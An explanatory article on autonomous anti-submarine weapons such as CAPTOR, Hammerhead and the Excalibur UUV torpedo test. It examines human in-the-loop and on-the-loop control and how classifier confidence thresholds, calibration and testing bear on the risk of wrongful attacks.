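# Autonomous anti-submarine weapons and human override of their targeting decisions

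## How submarines are hunted and what is proposed

Anti-submarine warfare aims to deny an enemy the effective use of submarines. A navy can do this by sinking them or, as the encyclopedia entry *Antisubmarine Warfare Systems* notes, by keeping them away from their targets. Navies hunt submarines with warships, aircraft, other submarines and, increasingly, uncrewed machines. Most of the submarines they hunt are either diesel-electric boats, which run on batteries under water and have to recharge them, or nuclear-powered boats, which can stay submerged for months. Some submarines, usually nuclear-powered, carry long-range missiles as part of a state's deterrent, and sinking one of these by mistake could have consequences far beyond the loss of the boat and its crew.

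People with headphones and screens still do most submarine hunting, but navies have long owned weapons that can finish a hunt alone. *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (Work, 2021) describes a moored US mine from 1979 that listened for submarines and could release a torpedo at one without human approval. Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, regards such weapons as safe when commanders use them properly, but others doubt this. One proposal for governing them would let the weapon attack only when its software's confidence in the target is high enough and no fixed rule forbids the attack, with or without a person who can approve or veto it. Each part of that proposal depends on some step of an ordinary submarine hunt, so this section describes the hunt first.

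### The steps of an attack

Military writers call the whole sequence a "kill chain", or "detect-to-engage" sequence, and divide it in slightly different ways. *Antisubmarine Warfare Systems* lists detecting, classifying, locating, tracking and attacking. A doctrine text from the Sri Lanka Navy puts locating before classifying. Crews go back and forth between the two, since locating an object more precisely often makes it easier to identify. For the question of delegation, it helps to split the attack into a decision and a shot, and to add an assessment afterwards, which gives six steps: detect, classify, locate, decide, fire, assess.

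Detection means only that a sensor has picked up something that might be a submarine. Navies call this a contact, and at this stage it may equally be a whale, a wreck or a rock. Classification means judging whether the contact is a submarine and, if so, whose and of what type. US Navy crews already grade their certainty with four labels, which Tom Phillips sets out in *Yes or No*: NONSUB, POSSUB (possible submarine), PROBSUB (probable) and CERTSUB (certain). Phillips, a retired US Navy officer, warns that CERTSUB is less certain than it sounds, because crews have given that label to breaking waves, pods of dolphins and floating debris. Traditionally, a crew could declare a contact NONSUB only after finding the harmless object that had caused the alarm.

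A machine's confidence score, the number a classifier gives for how likely a contact is to be a permitted target, serves the same purpose as those four labels, with finer gradations. The labels cover only whether there is a submarine, but a score that authorises an attack must also cover whose submarine it is.

Locating the contact means fixing its position and movement well enough for a weapon to reach it. A person or a machine must then decide whether to attack. This decision differs in kind from classification because it depends on orders, law, where friendly submarines are supposed to be, and what happens if the attacker waits. Phillips argues that close to an aircraft carrier a missed submarine is far more likely to be fatal than a false alarm, so the defenders should accept many false alarms. That advice is sensible when a false alarm wastes flying hours and sleep, but much worse if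 the defenders respond to every alarm with a torpedo, since the contact may be a friendly submarine with its crew aboard.

Part of the attack has been automatic since the Second World War. According to Work, the first mass-produced American weapon of this kind entered use in May 1943. It was a torpedo, dropped from aircraft, that used its own hydrophones (underwater microphones) to steer towards German submarines. After firing, the attacker must judge whether the weapon hit and what it hit, but there is little evidence to go on under water. Phillips remarks that even an oil slick can be a trick. An attacker who hits a whale or a rock, or misses a real submarine, may therefore never find out, and a navy's own records probably understate how often it attacks the wrong thing. A machine that depends on feedback to improve its judgement would lack the same information.

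### What sonar can tell, and what it can't

Submarine hunters use both acoustic and electromagnetic sensors, as Physics World explains, but they rely mostly on sound because it travels much farther through seawater than light or radio waves. Using sound to find objects is called sonar.

Passive sonar listens without sending out sound, so the listener stays hidden. Hydrophones turn sound in the water into electrical signals, which a computer displays for an operator to look at and listen to. A single passive sensor gives the direction of a sound but not its distance. Several sensors in different places can fix a position by crossing their bearings, according to *Sonar uses sound waves to 'see' in the water*, a page from NOAA, the US ocean agency. With only one bearing, the operator has to guess the range. Aaron Amick, a retired US Navy sonarman, writes in The War Zone's *How Warships Hunt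 For Enemy Submarines* that this guess becomes a point on the chart, and that the area where the submarine might be spreads out from that point with every minute.

Active sonar sends out a pulse and times the echo. The pulse travels to the object and back, so the distance is half the delay multiplied by the speed of sound in water, about 1,500 metres per second. An echo that returns after eight seconds comes from something about six kilometres away. Active sonar can detect a submarine that makes no noise, but the pulse also reveals the sender's presence. According to Amick, a submarine can hear the pulse from at least twice the distance at which the sender gets a usable echo.

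The acoustic signature, the pattern of sound that a given type of vessel makes, lets a listener do more than detect that something is there. Naval Doctrine Command's *Littoral Anti-Submarine Warfare Concept* (1998), a US Navy planning paper on coastal waters, traces it to machinery vibrating through the hull, the propeller turning, bubbles collapsing around the blades and water flowing over the boat. Each of these sounds has its own pattern, which varies with speed, depth and the state of the water. The word "signature" is therefore slightly misleading, because the same vessel can sound different at different times. A diesel-electric boat, for example, sounds very different running on its battery than running its engines.

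Perkins (2016), in *Alliance Airborne Anti-Submarine Warfare*, a study for a NATO-accredited air power centre, reports that passive listening can, with a good recording, identify a submarine's class and sometimes the individual boat. Active sonar, which relies on echoes, reveals much less. A very experienced operator might estimate a submarine's size from an echo, but Perkins found that, as of 2016, active sonar could not determine its class or even tell friend from foe. *How is sound used to find submarines?*, an educational page on ocean acoustics from DOSITS, reports that a skilled operator or a computer program can distinguish a submarine's echo from that of the seabed, a whale or a school of fish. This is compatible with Perkins's finding, because recognizing an echo as a submarine's does not establish whose submarine it is.

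Passive listening is less effective than it once was because submarines have become quieter. Perkins calculates the area covered by a field of 32 listening buoys dropped by an aircraft and spaced at five times the range at which each can typically hear its target. At a Cold War range of 3,000 yards, the field covers about 1,690 square miles. At 500 yards, a more realistic figure for a modern submarine, it covers 47, because the area shrinks with the square of the range. Background noise has also increased, roughly doubling every decade over half a century by Perkins's account, as shipping and offshore drilling have expanded. The U.S. Navy states in its public description of sonar that passive listening is no longer adequate for locating the quieter submarines and that active sonar has become necessary.

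The method that identifies submarines best is losing range and being replaced by the one that identifies them worst. This is a problem for any scheme that relies on a machine's certainty about its target.

The sea itself also makes submarines harder to detect. Sound bends where temperature and density change, and it can bounce off a layer of water almost as if it were solid. This leaves wedge-shaped blind spots that Amick calls shadow zones. Near the coast, where many submarines now operate, the water is more variable, and waves, rain, animals and small boats add noise, so a contact may be faint, brief and distorted.

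Correctly identifying a submarine's class may not show which navy owns it. Perkins lists Russian-built Kilo-class submarines in both the Iranian and Indian navies. Aircraft deal with a similar problem by answering an electronic challenge with a code that marks them as friendly. NATO had no equivalent standard for submarines when COE CSW, a centre for shallow-water operations, wrote its undated page *Identification of Friendly Submarines*, but the centre was helping to develop one. A neutral submarine would have no reason to carry such a code.

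### Who chooses the target

An autonomous weapon, as the term is used here, selects and engages targets after activation with no further human action. The US government's definition, which DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) quotes, is similar and includes weapons that an operator can override. A homing torpedo steers itself, but it is not autonomous in this sense if a crew picked out a particular submarine and fired at it, because the crew selected the target. Work distinguishes the two kinds of weapon by the order of events. A person chooses the target before activating an ordinary guided weapon, whereas an autonomous weapon selects its target after a person activates it.

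Writers usually describe the human role by its relation to a "loop" of decisions. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each attack. With a human on the loop, the weapon attacks unless a person stops it in time. With humans out of the loop, nobody is involved after the weapon is activated.

An imagined case shows why it matters to distinguish a submarine's class from its nationality. Two countries are at war, and one has sent an uncrewed underwater vehicle (UUV) armed with torpedoes to patrol a strait. Its hydrophones pick up a faint, steady hum. The classifier compares the sound with its library of signatures, finds a close match to a class of submarine that the enemy operates, and returns a score of 0.96. The class is correct, but the submarine belongs to a neutral country that bought the same model.

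With a human in the loop, the UUV reports the contact to headquarters and holds its fire. The duty officer has been notified that the neutral navy is moving a submarine through the strait that night, and refuses consent. If either the report or the reply fails to arrive, the UUV does not attack. This protects the neutral crew, but an enemy submarine would also have been left to continue towards ships it might attack.

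If the same officer is on the loop, the UUV sends the same report and then starts a countdown of, say, ten minutes. It fires the torpedo when the countdown ends unless it receives a stop order, even if the report never reached the officer. The officer has the same notice on the desk and the same grounds for doubt, but now has to read the report, find the notice and get a stop order to the UUV before the time runs out.

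When humans are out of the loop, the UUV sends them no report. An officer made the last human decision when sending it to the strait, perhaps weeks earlier, with a list of targets and a set of limits. The notice about the neutral submarine may not have existed then.

If no message gets through, the neutral boat in this example is spared under the first arrangement and attacked under the second. Messages to and from a submerged vehicle are slow and often fail, so this case needs to be planned for. A human on the loop who cannot get a message through is out of the loop for that contact, whatever the manual calls the arrangement. The encyclopedia entry *Warfare* (2026) counts an automatic sentry gun as out of the loop because it picks and shoots its own targets faster than anyone could react, even though a commander can switch it off. The entry calls the difference between such a gun and on-the-loop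 weapons one of degree. For an underwater weapon, a practical test would be whether a stop order could arrive before the shot.

*Warfare* uses "semi-autonomous" for weapons with a human on the loop, whereas Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* equates the Pentagon's use of the term with a human in the loop. A weapon's label can also change with how it is used. Just Security gives the example of the Altius, an armed drone that could do more than its users allow. Its maker, Anduril, has marketed it as having an operator on the loop, but according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, the operator has to make the final decision on each target.

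### The proposed rule

The proposal turns all this into a test that software can run. Write *s* for the confidence score of a contact and *t* for the confidence threshold, the score below which the weapon may not attack. An exclusion rule is a fixed rule that forbids an attack whatever the score, for example outside a set area or above a set depth. The weapon may attack only if:

- *s* ≥ *t*, and
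- no exclusion rule applies, and
- in some versions, a human has consented (in the loop) or has not vetoed within the time allowed (on the loop).

The proposal combines older ideas. Work describes how US autonomous weapons have been restricted to libraries of approved targets, with limits on how large an area they may search and for how long. Those limits were not always enough for the Pentagon, which developed and successfully tested a flying weapon that hunted for missile launchers but declined to field it. The risk of hitting the wrong thing seemed too high, and it grew with the area and duration of the search. The proposal adds an explicit number that somebody has to choose and defend.

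Each condition can only prevent attacks, so adding an exclusion rule or a veto to an existing weapon never produces a shot that the other conditions would have blocked. This advantage holds only if nothing else changes. A navy that trusts its officers to catch mistakes may feel free to lower the threshold, and could end up with more wrongful attacks (attacks on anything that is not a permitted target) than before. Stricter conditions can also cause missed targets. Phillips explains that when human crews apply a stricter standard for calling something a submarine, they raise fewer false alarms but miss more submarines.

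With a threshold of 0.95, the neutral submarine's score of 0.96 passes the test. If the submarine is deep enough and inside the patrol area, no exclusion rule applies, and the version without a human fires. A threshold of 0.97 would have prevented the attack, but more or less by luck, because the classifier was right about the class and the stricter threshold would also have spared an enemy submarine with the same score. An exclusion rule prohibiting attacks along the neutral's announced route would have prevented the attack for the right reason, if someone had loaded the rule. The officer with the notice would have done the same, if the report had got through.

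Whether the proposal is any good then turns on four questions.

1. What does the number mean? A score of 0.96 justifies confidence only if about 96 of every 100 contacts with that score really are permitted targets, in the waters where the weapon is operating.
2. What can the rules guarantee? A ban on firing outside an area is only as reliable as the weapon's knowledge of its own position, and no list of rules covers a danger that its authors failed to foresee.
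3. Can a human be reached? Consent and veto both need a message to get through in time, and they fail in opposite directions when it doesn't.
4. Would that human catch an error? The officer in the example had a notice that the machine lacked. An officer who sees only the score and the recording behind it has much less to go on.

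## Torpedoes, mines and uncrewed submarines that choose their own targets

A homing torpedo, an encapsulated torpedo mine and an armed UUV can all finish a submarine hunt without human help, but they differ in when somebody picks the target. A crew fires a homing torpedo at a contact it already has. A torpedo mine is a moored capsule that listens for submarines and releases a homing torpedo at one, and the crew that lays it doesn't know which vessel will come along, if any. An armed UUV moves about and may meet vessels nobody anticipated when it left port. The proposed rule adds little for the homing torpedo, because a person has already chosen the target. For the mine and the UUV, it may be the only safeguard against sinking a misclassified vessel.

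### Homing torpedoes

The American torpedo of May 1943 that Work describes was the Mark 24, which the US Navy officially called a mine to hide what it was. It travelled at about 12 knots, slower than a German submarine on the surface but faster than one under water, so aircrews waited for the submarine to dive and then dropped the torpedo close to where it had gone down.

The torpedo was crude, but using it was fairly safe because the aircrew had usually seen the submarine on the surface a minute or so earlier. The torpedo only had to find something noisy in the small patch of sea where the submarine had just dived. It couldn't tell a German submarine from an American one, but it seldom needed to because the crew had already identified the target by sight.

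The US Navy's current heavyweight torpedo, the Mk 48, weighs about 3,700 pounds (1,700 kg). It is built to attack both surface ships and submarines (Allison, *British drone submarine fires torpedo off Scotland*, 2026). The crew that fired it can correct its course through a wire trailing back to their submarine. If the wire breaks, the torpedo continues using its own sonar, and if it misses, it can turn around and attack again.

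A torpedo makes some choices itself near the end of its run, such as which echo to chase and whether to make another pass. If another vessel crosses its path, the torpedo may attack that one instead. The main protection against this is that the torpedo runs for only a short time and distance. The US Navy says only that the Mk 48 travels faster than 28 knots and has a range of more than five miles. A torpedo that just met both figures would cover the five miles in about nine minutes. The real figures are secret and presumably higher, but the crew's decision still comes only minutes before the explosion, and the crew has at least some idea of what else is nearby.

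How much a crew decides when it fires a torpedo depends on what it knows at the time. A crew that has tracked a submarine for an hour and identified its class has fully chosen its target. If the crew instead hears an incoming torpedo and fires back along the same bearing, it chooses little more than a direction, and the weapon picks whatever it finds there. Both shots use the same torpedo, and both would probably count as human decisions under official definitions.

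### CAPTOR, the mine that waited

The moored American mine from 1979 that Work cites as an example was the Mark 60 CAPTOR, short for "encapsulated torpedo". Goodyear Aerospace won the production contract in 1972 and built the mines between 1978 and 1986. The US Navy kept them in service until 2001.

Planners wanted CAPTOR for the Greenland–Iceland–UK gap, the stretches of ocean that Soviet submarines from Arctic bases had to cross to reach shipping in the Atlantic. An ordinary mine damages only vessels that come close to it, so blocking a deep passage hundreds of kilometres wide would take a huge number of mines. CAPTOR could send its torpedo after a submarine up to 8,000 yards (7.3 km) away, and the navy hoped this range would make minefields cheaper.

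Each mine consisted of a Mark 46 lightweight torpedo inside an aluminium shell, anchored to the seabed. Ships, submarines and aircraft, including the B-52 bomber, could lay it. It then listened passively for passing vessels for weeks or months. When its electronics classified a sound as coming from a hostile submarine, the torpedo left the shell, searched in a circle or a weaving path, and homed in on what it found.

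This means the capsule determined whether to release a torpedo in response to a sound, and the torpedo then selected its own target. The capsule could correctly identify a Soviet submarine several kilometres away and release a torpedo that hit something else on the way. Any confidence score from such a weapon applies only to the capsule's classification at release, so a threshold on that score can't prevent the torpedo's later errors.

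CAPTOR most needed to distinguish submarines from surface ships, because ships would pass over it constantly and nearly all of them would be harmless or friendly. Published accounts add that it could tell hostile submarines from friendly ones by their sound. There is some reason to believe this, since Perkins found that a good recording can reveal a submarine's class, and Soviet submarines of the 1970s were noisy. But a mine that waits for months gets only one chance to record a passing submarine, whatever the weather, and the recording may be poor.

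A mine's location could help identify its targets. NATO knew where it had laid its mines and could tell its own submarines to keep clear, so in wartime a submarine crossing the line of mines would very probably be Soviet. A mediocre classifier can do well under such conditions, but the same classifier would do worse in a strait that several navies use.

The clearest official verdict on CAPTOR concerns quantity. In June 1980 the US General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, summarized its recent reviews of major weapons in *Issues Identified in 21 Recently Published Major Weapon System Reports*. Its only finding on CAPTOR was that the navy needed more of them than it planned to buy. It gave no rate of correct classifications and no count of torpedoes released at the wrong target.

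The GAO summary contains no evidence either way on whether CAPTOR could tell its targets apart. GAO gave most systems a single line, about whatever seemed most pressing to Congress. It did criticise performance where it saw cause, reporting technical trouble with two towed sonar arrays and software problems in the Aegis air-defence system. But its complaint that there were too few CAPTORs assumed that the weapon was worth having.

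The number of mines needed for a barrier was a worry. Each mine covered a circle about 14.6 km across, and Iceland is roughly 800 km from Scotland, so a single line of mines with their circles just touching would take 55. That figure makes no allowance for failures, gaps at the edges or the passage on the other side of Iceland. Each mine cost $113,000 in 1978 and as much as $377,000 by 1986. A navy that wants a reliable barrier has to lay several lines, and every extra mine is another weapon classifying passing vessels without human supervision.

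The United States never used CAPTOR in war, and most of the mines spent most of the weapon's twenty-two years of service in storage. Those years show that a navy could own such a weapon without a publicly known accident, but they provide little evidence of how a field of the mines would have behaved after two months on the seabed.

### Hammerhead, its successor

The US Navy has since returned to the idea with Hammerhead, which General Dynamics Mission Systems has been developing since 2021. *Navy expands production of GDMS Hammerhead undersea warfare system*, in Military & Aerospace Electronics, reports that in 2026 the navy ordered 188 more of the weapons and eight sets of support equipment for $229.7 million, or about $1.2 million per weapon. The work is due to be finished by October 2028. The navy did not invite competing bids, saying that no other company could meet the requirements and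 that it lacked complete technical data to give to one.

Like CAPTOR, Hammerhead holds a lightweight torpedo in a sealed, moored container. According to the published description, the system has sensors to detect a submarine, onboard processing to classify it, a communications link, and the torpedo, which the navy calls an "effector". Military & Aerospace Electronics lists modern sensors, "machine autonomy" and communications as the advances on CAPTOR, and stresses that the weapon has to work where communications are unreliable. Power is also a constraint, because a moored weapon has to run its sensors and classifier for a long time on the energy it carries.

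The navy also plans to have uncrewed submarines lay the mines, which adds a stage to the chain. The last people involved with CAPTOR were the crew who dropped it, and they knew where it was and what the sea conditions were that day. With Hammerhead, an officer may approve a mission, a UUV may then travel for days to the chosen spot, and the mine may wait there for weeks before anything passes. The position of the minefield, and with it any exclusion rule tied to an area, then depends on how accurately the UUV navigated.

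The navy has said publicly that Hammerhead can detect, classify and engage targets, but not whether a person must approve each release. A commander might use the communications link to switch a whole minefield on at the start of a war and off at the end, which would shorten the period of danger but leave every targeting decision to the mines. Alternatively, a mine could use the link to report a contact and wait for consent, or to report only after it has fired.

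All of these are plausible and compatible with "has communications". The word "autonomy" is just as ambiguous, because it could describe the classifier alone or the whole sequence up to the shot. Mines have worked without human approval for well over a century, so the safer guess is that Hammerhead can too, whether or not its operators end up allowing it. Whether US policy on autonomous weapons applies to mines is a separate legal question.

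### Excalibur and the order to fire

Whoever lays a mine can study the area beforehand, including its shipping lanes, its fishing grounds and which navies go there. This is harder with an armed UUV, which passes through many areas on a long patrol and may follow a contact into one that nobody studied.

Until recently navies used large UUVs mostly to watch and listen. In July 2026 American and Australian forces were still testing them to protect seabed infrastructure (Rafidiarimanda, *The first Signature Project under Pillar 2 making headway*, 2026). On 13 September 2026, at a test range on the north-west coast of Scotland, the British UUV XV Excalibur launched an American Mk 48 torpedo. The UK and US governments said that neither country had fired a torpedo from an uncrewed underwater vessel before.

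Excalibur is 12 metres long and two metres wide and displaces 19 tonnes, according to Naval Today's *UK's uncrewed submarine fires torpedo in historic AUKUS trial* (2026). The Plymouth company MSubs built it as an experimental vehicle. The Mk 48 torpedo is too big to fit inside, so it was carried underneath, as pictured in Udinmwen's *US Navy puts its Mk 48 torpedo on British robotic submarine* (2026). The torpedo weighs nearly a tenth as much as the vehicle displaces, so releasing it cleanly was presumably a separate engineering problem.

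The test was part of AUKUS, the security partnership between Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States. According to Rafidiarimanda, the US Navy's office for rapid development had approved the project in February 2026, so it took about seven months to go from approval to launch.

Officials said that the launch validated the mechanical, electrical and software connections between an American torpedo and a British vehicle. The vehicle could carry the torpedo, exchange signals with it and release it on command. The launch also showed that a heavyweight torpedo can be launched without a crewed submarine, which was reasonable to doubt before September.

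The result was also narrow. The weapon was an exercise torpedo, which Rafidiarimanda describes as inert, although the British government called the event a "live firing". According to Allison's summary of the US Navy's statement, the work focused on the interfaces between the weapon and the vehicle. Neither that account nor the British one credits Excalibur with finding a submarine, classifying it or judging whether to attack. Those are the steps that matter for the proposed rule, and a successful launch does not show how well a machine would perform them.

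The partners' follow-on project, CUTLASS, will use Anduril's Dive-XL UUV. Naval Today reports that the project will deal with command and control and "tactical employment scenarios", meaning who tells the vehicle to fire and in what circumstances. If those questions belong to the next phase, the September test probably did not answer them.

Some of the press nevertheless attributed the order to fire to AI. Antipov (2026) wrote in a Russian headline, *Беспилотная подлодка впервые выпустила тяжёлую торпеду по приказу ИИ*, that an uncrewed submarine had fired a heavy torpedo for the first time "on the order of AI".

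The official accounts do not support this. The British announcement, the Prime Minister's Office's *Prime Minister drives global work on artificial intelligence at UNGA* (2026), says that the UK and the US "conducted" the firing. Admiral Daryl Caudle, the head of the US Navy, likewise said that "we can seamlessly launch" the torpedo from a British vehicle. Neither statement attributes the order to an AI or identifies a person who gave it, so the public record leaves the matter open, but a human order is more likely. Engineers testing whether a torpedo separates properly from a new vehicle don't need software to choose the moment, and on a test range they have good reason not to let it.

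The mistake, if it is one, has two likely sources. The British press release mentioned the torpedo launch and a new UK–US partnership on AI and autonomy in the same sentence, so a hurried reader could easily merge them. The other source may be the equipment. Shephard's *AUKUS heavyweight torpedo test raises questions over future armed UUV requirements* reports that Excalibur carried a specialist management system to fire and control the torpedo. A system that fires a torpedo may only pass on the signal, as a trigger does. Reporters also disagree on simpler facts, such as the version of the torpedo. Shephard says it was a Mod 4, while Rafidiarimanda, citing another outlet, says it was a Mod 7.

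A person could in principle have given the order from far away. The Royal Navy (2025) announced that it had communicated with Excalibur while the vehicle was submerged on the other side of the world, during an exercise in Australia. This shows that a link is possible under favourable conditions that the operators arranged in advance. Communication would be harder on a wartime patrol, with an enemy listening for transmissions.

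### The attack at Novorossiysk

Ukraine used uncrewed underwater vehicles as weapons before Britain and America did, sending some called "Sub Sea Baby" against the Russian fleet in the Black Sea, as Rafidiarimanda points out. On 15 December 2025 Ukraine's security service, the SBU, said that these drones had hit a Russian submarine of the improved Kilo class in the port of Novorossiysk, causing critical damage and putting it out of action. Russia's Black Sea Fleet said the attack had damaged no ship or submarine and injured no crew, and the Russian defence ministry released footage of a submarine that looked intact. Satellite images showed damage to the quay near the submarine's stern, which suggests that something exploded there, but they couldn't show whether the hull was damaged below the waterline.

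Even if the Ukrainian claim is entirely true, we can learn little from the attack about machines that choose their own targets. The submarine was tied up at a known berth in an enemy naval base, so people could select it beforehand and the drone only had to reach it, whether someone steered it all the way or it followed a programmed route (the SBU has said little about which). The drone had no contact to classify, and a neutral submarine was very unlikely to be at that quay. In terms of who chose the target and when, the drone was closer to a homing torpedo on a very long run than to an armed UUV on patrol.

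The dispute mainly shows how hard it is to assess an attack afterwards. The attack took place beside a harbour quay, with cameras running and satellites overhead, yet the two sides gave opposite accounts of the result.

### How the three compare

The table takes the mine and the UUV in their least supervised form, with no person approving or vetoing individual attacks.

| | Time from the last human decision to the attack | Area in which it can attack | Vessels it might meet |
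|---|---|---|---|
| Homing torpedo, such as the Mk 48 | Minutes | A few kilometres around a known contact | The target, and occasionally a bystander |
| Torpedo mine, such as CAPTOR | Weeks or months | A fixed circle, about 170 km² for CAPTOR | Everything that passes that spot while the mine is active |
| Armed UUV on patrol | Days to months, depending on its endurance | Wherever the patrol takes it | Everything along the route, including vessels its planners never considered |

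The entries for the UUV depend more on its orders than on its design. While its link works, a UUV that reports each contact and waits for consent is much like a submarine whose crew sits ashore, and the time in the first column shrinks to minutes. If the same vehicle has permission to fire when it can't reach anyone, it becomes something like a moving minefield. A buyer or an arms inspector could not tell from the hull which orders it had.

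The last two columns are easy to run together, since it seems natural that a weapon which covers more sea will meet more vessels. Simple arithmetic shows that this is mostly wrong. If submarines are scattered at random and move in random directions, the number that come within reach of a stationary mine is roughly

*N* = *D* × 2*R* × *v* × *T*

where *D* is the number of submarines per square kilometre, *R* the weapon's reach, *v* the submarines' speed and *T* the time for which the weapon is active. Take CAPTOR's reach of 7.3 km and suppose, purely for illustration, one submarine per 100,000 km², moving at 10 km/h. Over 90 days about three submarines would come within reach.

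A UUV with the same reach, patrolling at 5 km/h for the same 90 days, would cover some 158,000 km² if it never crossed its own track. That is more than 900 times the area of the mine's circle, yet the UUV would meet only about 6% more submarines. The number of encounters depends on the speed of the searcher and the submarines relative to each other, and when courses are random, a slow searcher adds little to that speed. The submarines' own movement accounts for most encounters, and it brings them within reach of a stationary mine too.

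The corresponding risk for a homing torpedo is small. On the same assumptions, the chance that a second submarine is inside a circle of CAPTOR's size at a given moment is about one in 600.

On this account, the mine and the UUV run a similar number of risks, and both run far more than the torpedo because they stay active for months. Real submarines do not move at random, however, and navies lay mines in narrow passages with heavy traffic, so a mine may well meet more vessels than a UUV in the open ocean. Movement changes the variety of vessels and conditions a weapon encounters. The three submarines that pass a mine all use the same strait, so a navy can list the strait's users in advance and measure the noise and temperature of its water. The UUV may meet its three in three different seas, which differ in the navies present, the background noise and the conditions that can make a harmless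 object sound like a submarine.

Surface ships also make up most of the traffic. If they are a hundred times as common as submarines and move at 25 km/h, about 800 of them would pass within reach of the mine in the same 90 days, and its classifier would have to classify every one correctly.

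## What a confidence threshold means and how one could be set

The proposed rule allows an attack only when a contact's confidence score *s* reaches a threshold *t*. If about 800 surface ships pass a mine in 90 days, as in the example above, the choice of *t* largely determines how many of them the mine attacks. A navy can calculate a sensible value for *t* once it has settled what the score measures, how rare real targets are, and how much worse a wrongful attack is than a missed target.

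### Three meanings of "95% confident"

The phrase can refer to a raw classifier score, a calibrated probability or a success rate in tests.

A raw score is the number the software produces. Most modern classifiers finish by converting their internal results into positive numbers that add up to one, so the output looks like a set of probabilities. The conversion does not make those numbers match how often the classifier is right. Two classifiers may rank a hundred recordings in the same order, from least to most like a submarine, yet one may give a particular recording 0.95 and the other 0.70. That recording would meet a threshold of 0.95 in a weapon that used the first classifier but not in one that used the second.

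A calibrated probability matches the actual frequency of targets. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (Flores, Smith and colleagues, 2025), a paper on medical software, defines calibration as P(target | *s*) = *s*, so 95% of the contacts scored 0.95 are targets. To calibrate a classifier, engineers run it on contacts whose identity they know, count how many contacts at each score are targets, and adjust the scores to match.

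The rule needs calibration, but calibration alone is not enough. Flores and colleagues point out that a forecast that gives every case the average rate is perfectly calibrated and useless. If 5 of every 1,000 contacts are targets, a classifier could be calibrated by scoring every contact 0.005 without using the sound.

Recalibration also does not make a classifier better at telling contacts apart. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, found that the usual methods rarely change the order in which a classifier ranks its cases, because they only stretch or compress the scale of its confidence scores. If a whale scores higher than a submarine before recalibration, it will almost always do so afterwards, and any threshold low enough to let the weapon attack the submarine will also let it attack the whale.

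A classifier's success rate in tests depends partly on what share of the test contacts are targets. If 5 contacts in 1,000 are targets, a classifier that never reports a target is right 99.5% of the time. The rate also depends on whether the test cases are new to the classifier. *UniqueShip* (Hashemi, Stout and colleagues, 2026) examined public collections of ship noise that researchers use to train and test classifiers. Researchers usually split such collections at random, which puts recordings of the same ship into both the training set and the test set. A classifier can then do well by memorizing individual ships, and an engineer could report the inflated score in good faith. When Hashemi and colleagues kept all recordings of each ship in the same set, accuracy fell from 82% to 35% on one collection and from 71% to 59% on another.

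### When real targets are rare

Suppose a weapon meets 1,000 contacts, of which 5 are permitted targets. Its classifier catches 95% of the targets and wrongly flags only 1% of everything else. It therefore flags 5 × 0.95 = 4.75 real targets and 995 × 0.01 = 9.95 other contacts. If the weapon attacks everything it flags, only 4.75 of 14.7 attacks, about 32%, are on permitted targets.

The 95% and 1% figures describe the classifier's performance on each kind of contact separately, but the share of attacks that are correct also depends on how many contacts of each kind there are. There are 199 harmless contacts for every target, so a 1% error rate among them produces more attacks than the targets do.

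Two descriptions of the same weapon can therefore both be true. In the example, the weapon wrongly attacks about 1% of all contacts, but 68% of its attacks are wrongful. A seller would presumably advertise the 1% figure, although a neutral navy would want to know the 68% figure. *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* (2026), a statistics paper on when to trust a model's output, distinguishes the risk over all cases from the risk among the cases on which a system acts, and treats both as legitimate to control.

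For 95% of attacks to be right while the classifier still catches 95% of targets, the weapon can make only 0.25 wrongful attacks per 1,000 contacts. This requires cutting the classifier's wrongful-flag rate from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 4,000.

A navy could partly achieve this by raising the threshold on its existing classifier, but it would miss more targets. The table shows how this might work, assuming that the classifier is calibrated for these waters and that its underlying scores for targets and for other contacts follow two bell curves of equal width, which is a textbook simplification.

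| Threshold *t* | Targets attacked, of 5 | Other contacts attacked, of 995 | Share of attacks that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 4.75 | 9.95 | 32% |
| 0.50 | 3.7 | 0.45 | 89% |
| 0.74 | 3.3 | 0.17 | 95% |
| 0.95 | 2.3 | 0.02 | 99% |
| 0.99 | 1.5 | 0.004 | 99.8% |

The classifier in the example has a threshold of about 0.02, so it attacks contacts with as little as a 2% chance of being a target. Raising the threshold to 0.95 nearly eliminates wrongful attacks but lets more than half the targets escape.

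The table also shows that requiring at least 95% confidence for each attack is different from requiring 95% of attacks to be right. A threshold of 0.74 is enough to get 95% of attacks right, because most contacts above it score much higher and pull up the average. A weapon with that threshold would still sometimes attack a contact that had about a one-in-four chance of being something other than the target. A policy that sets a threshold should specify which rule applies.

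### How much testing a claim needs

If a maker claims a wrongful-flag rate of 1 in 4,000, testers can check it by presenting the classifier with harmless contacts and counting the errors. If the true error rate is *q*, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* independent trials is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives *n* ≈ 3/*q*, known as the rule of three. For *q* = 1/4,000, testers need about 12,000 trials without an error to say with 95% confidence that the true rate is no higher. This 95% describes the strength of the test and is unrelated to the score of any contact. If one error occurs, the requirement rises to about 19,000 trials.

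Testing the attacks directly is no quicker. A run of 59 correct attacks would show with the same confidence that at least 95% of attacks are correct. But a classifier this good flags only about 5 contacts in 1,000 for attack, so collecting 59 attacks under realistic conditions again takes about 12,000 contacts.

The trials also have to be independent, and recordings of the same ship are not. Hashemi and colleagues assembled UniqueShip, the largest open collection of its kind, to avoid shared vessels. It contains nearly 2.5 million five-second samples from 4,218 vessels. Counting one trial per vessel, it provides about a third of the trials the test needs. When the researchers doubled the number of vessels, accuracy rose by about 2.5 percentage points, whereas doubling the hours of recording added only about one.

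A navy could still gather 12,000 trials with surface ships. These ships broadcast their identity by radio, so testers could record them with a listening capsule that has no torpedo and check the classifier's answers later. At 800 ships per capsule in 90 days, fifteen capsules would record 12,000 passes, although many would be repeat visits. Evidence would be much harder to gather for friendly submarines, and attacking one would be the most serious mistake. If a navy arranged 60 passes by friendly submarines and the classifier spared all of them, the navy could conclude from the rule of three only that the classifier wrongly attacks fewer than 1 in 20.

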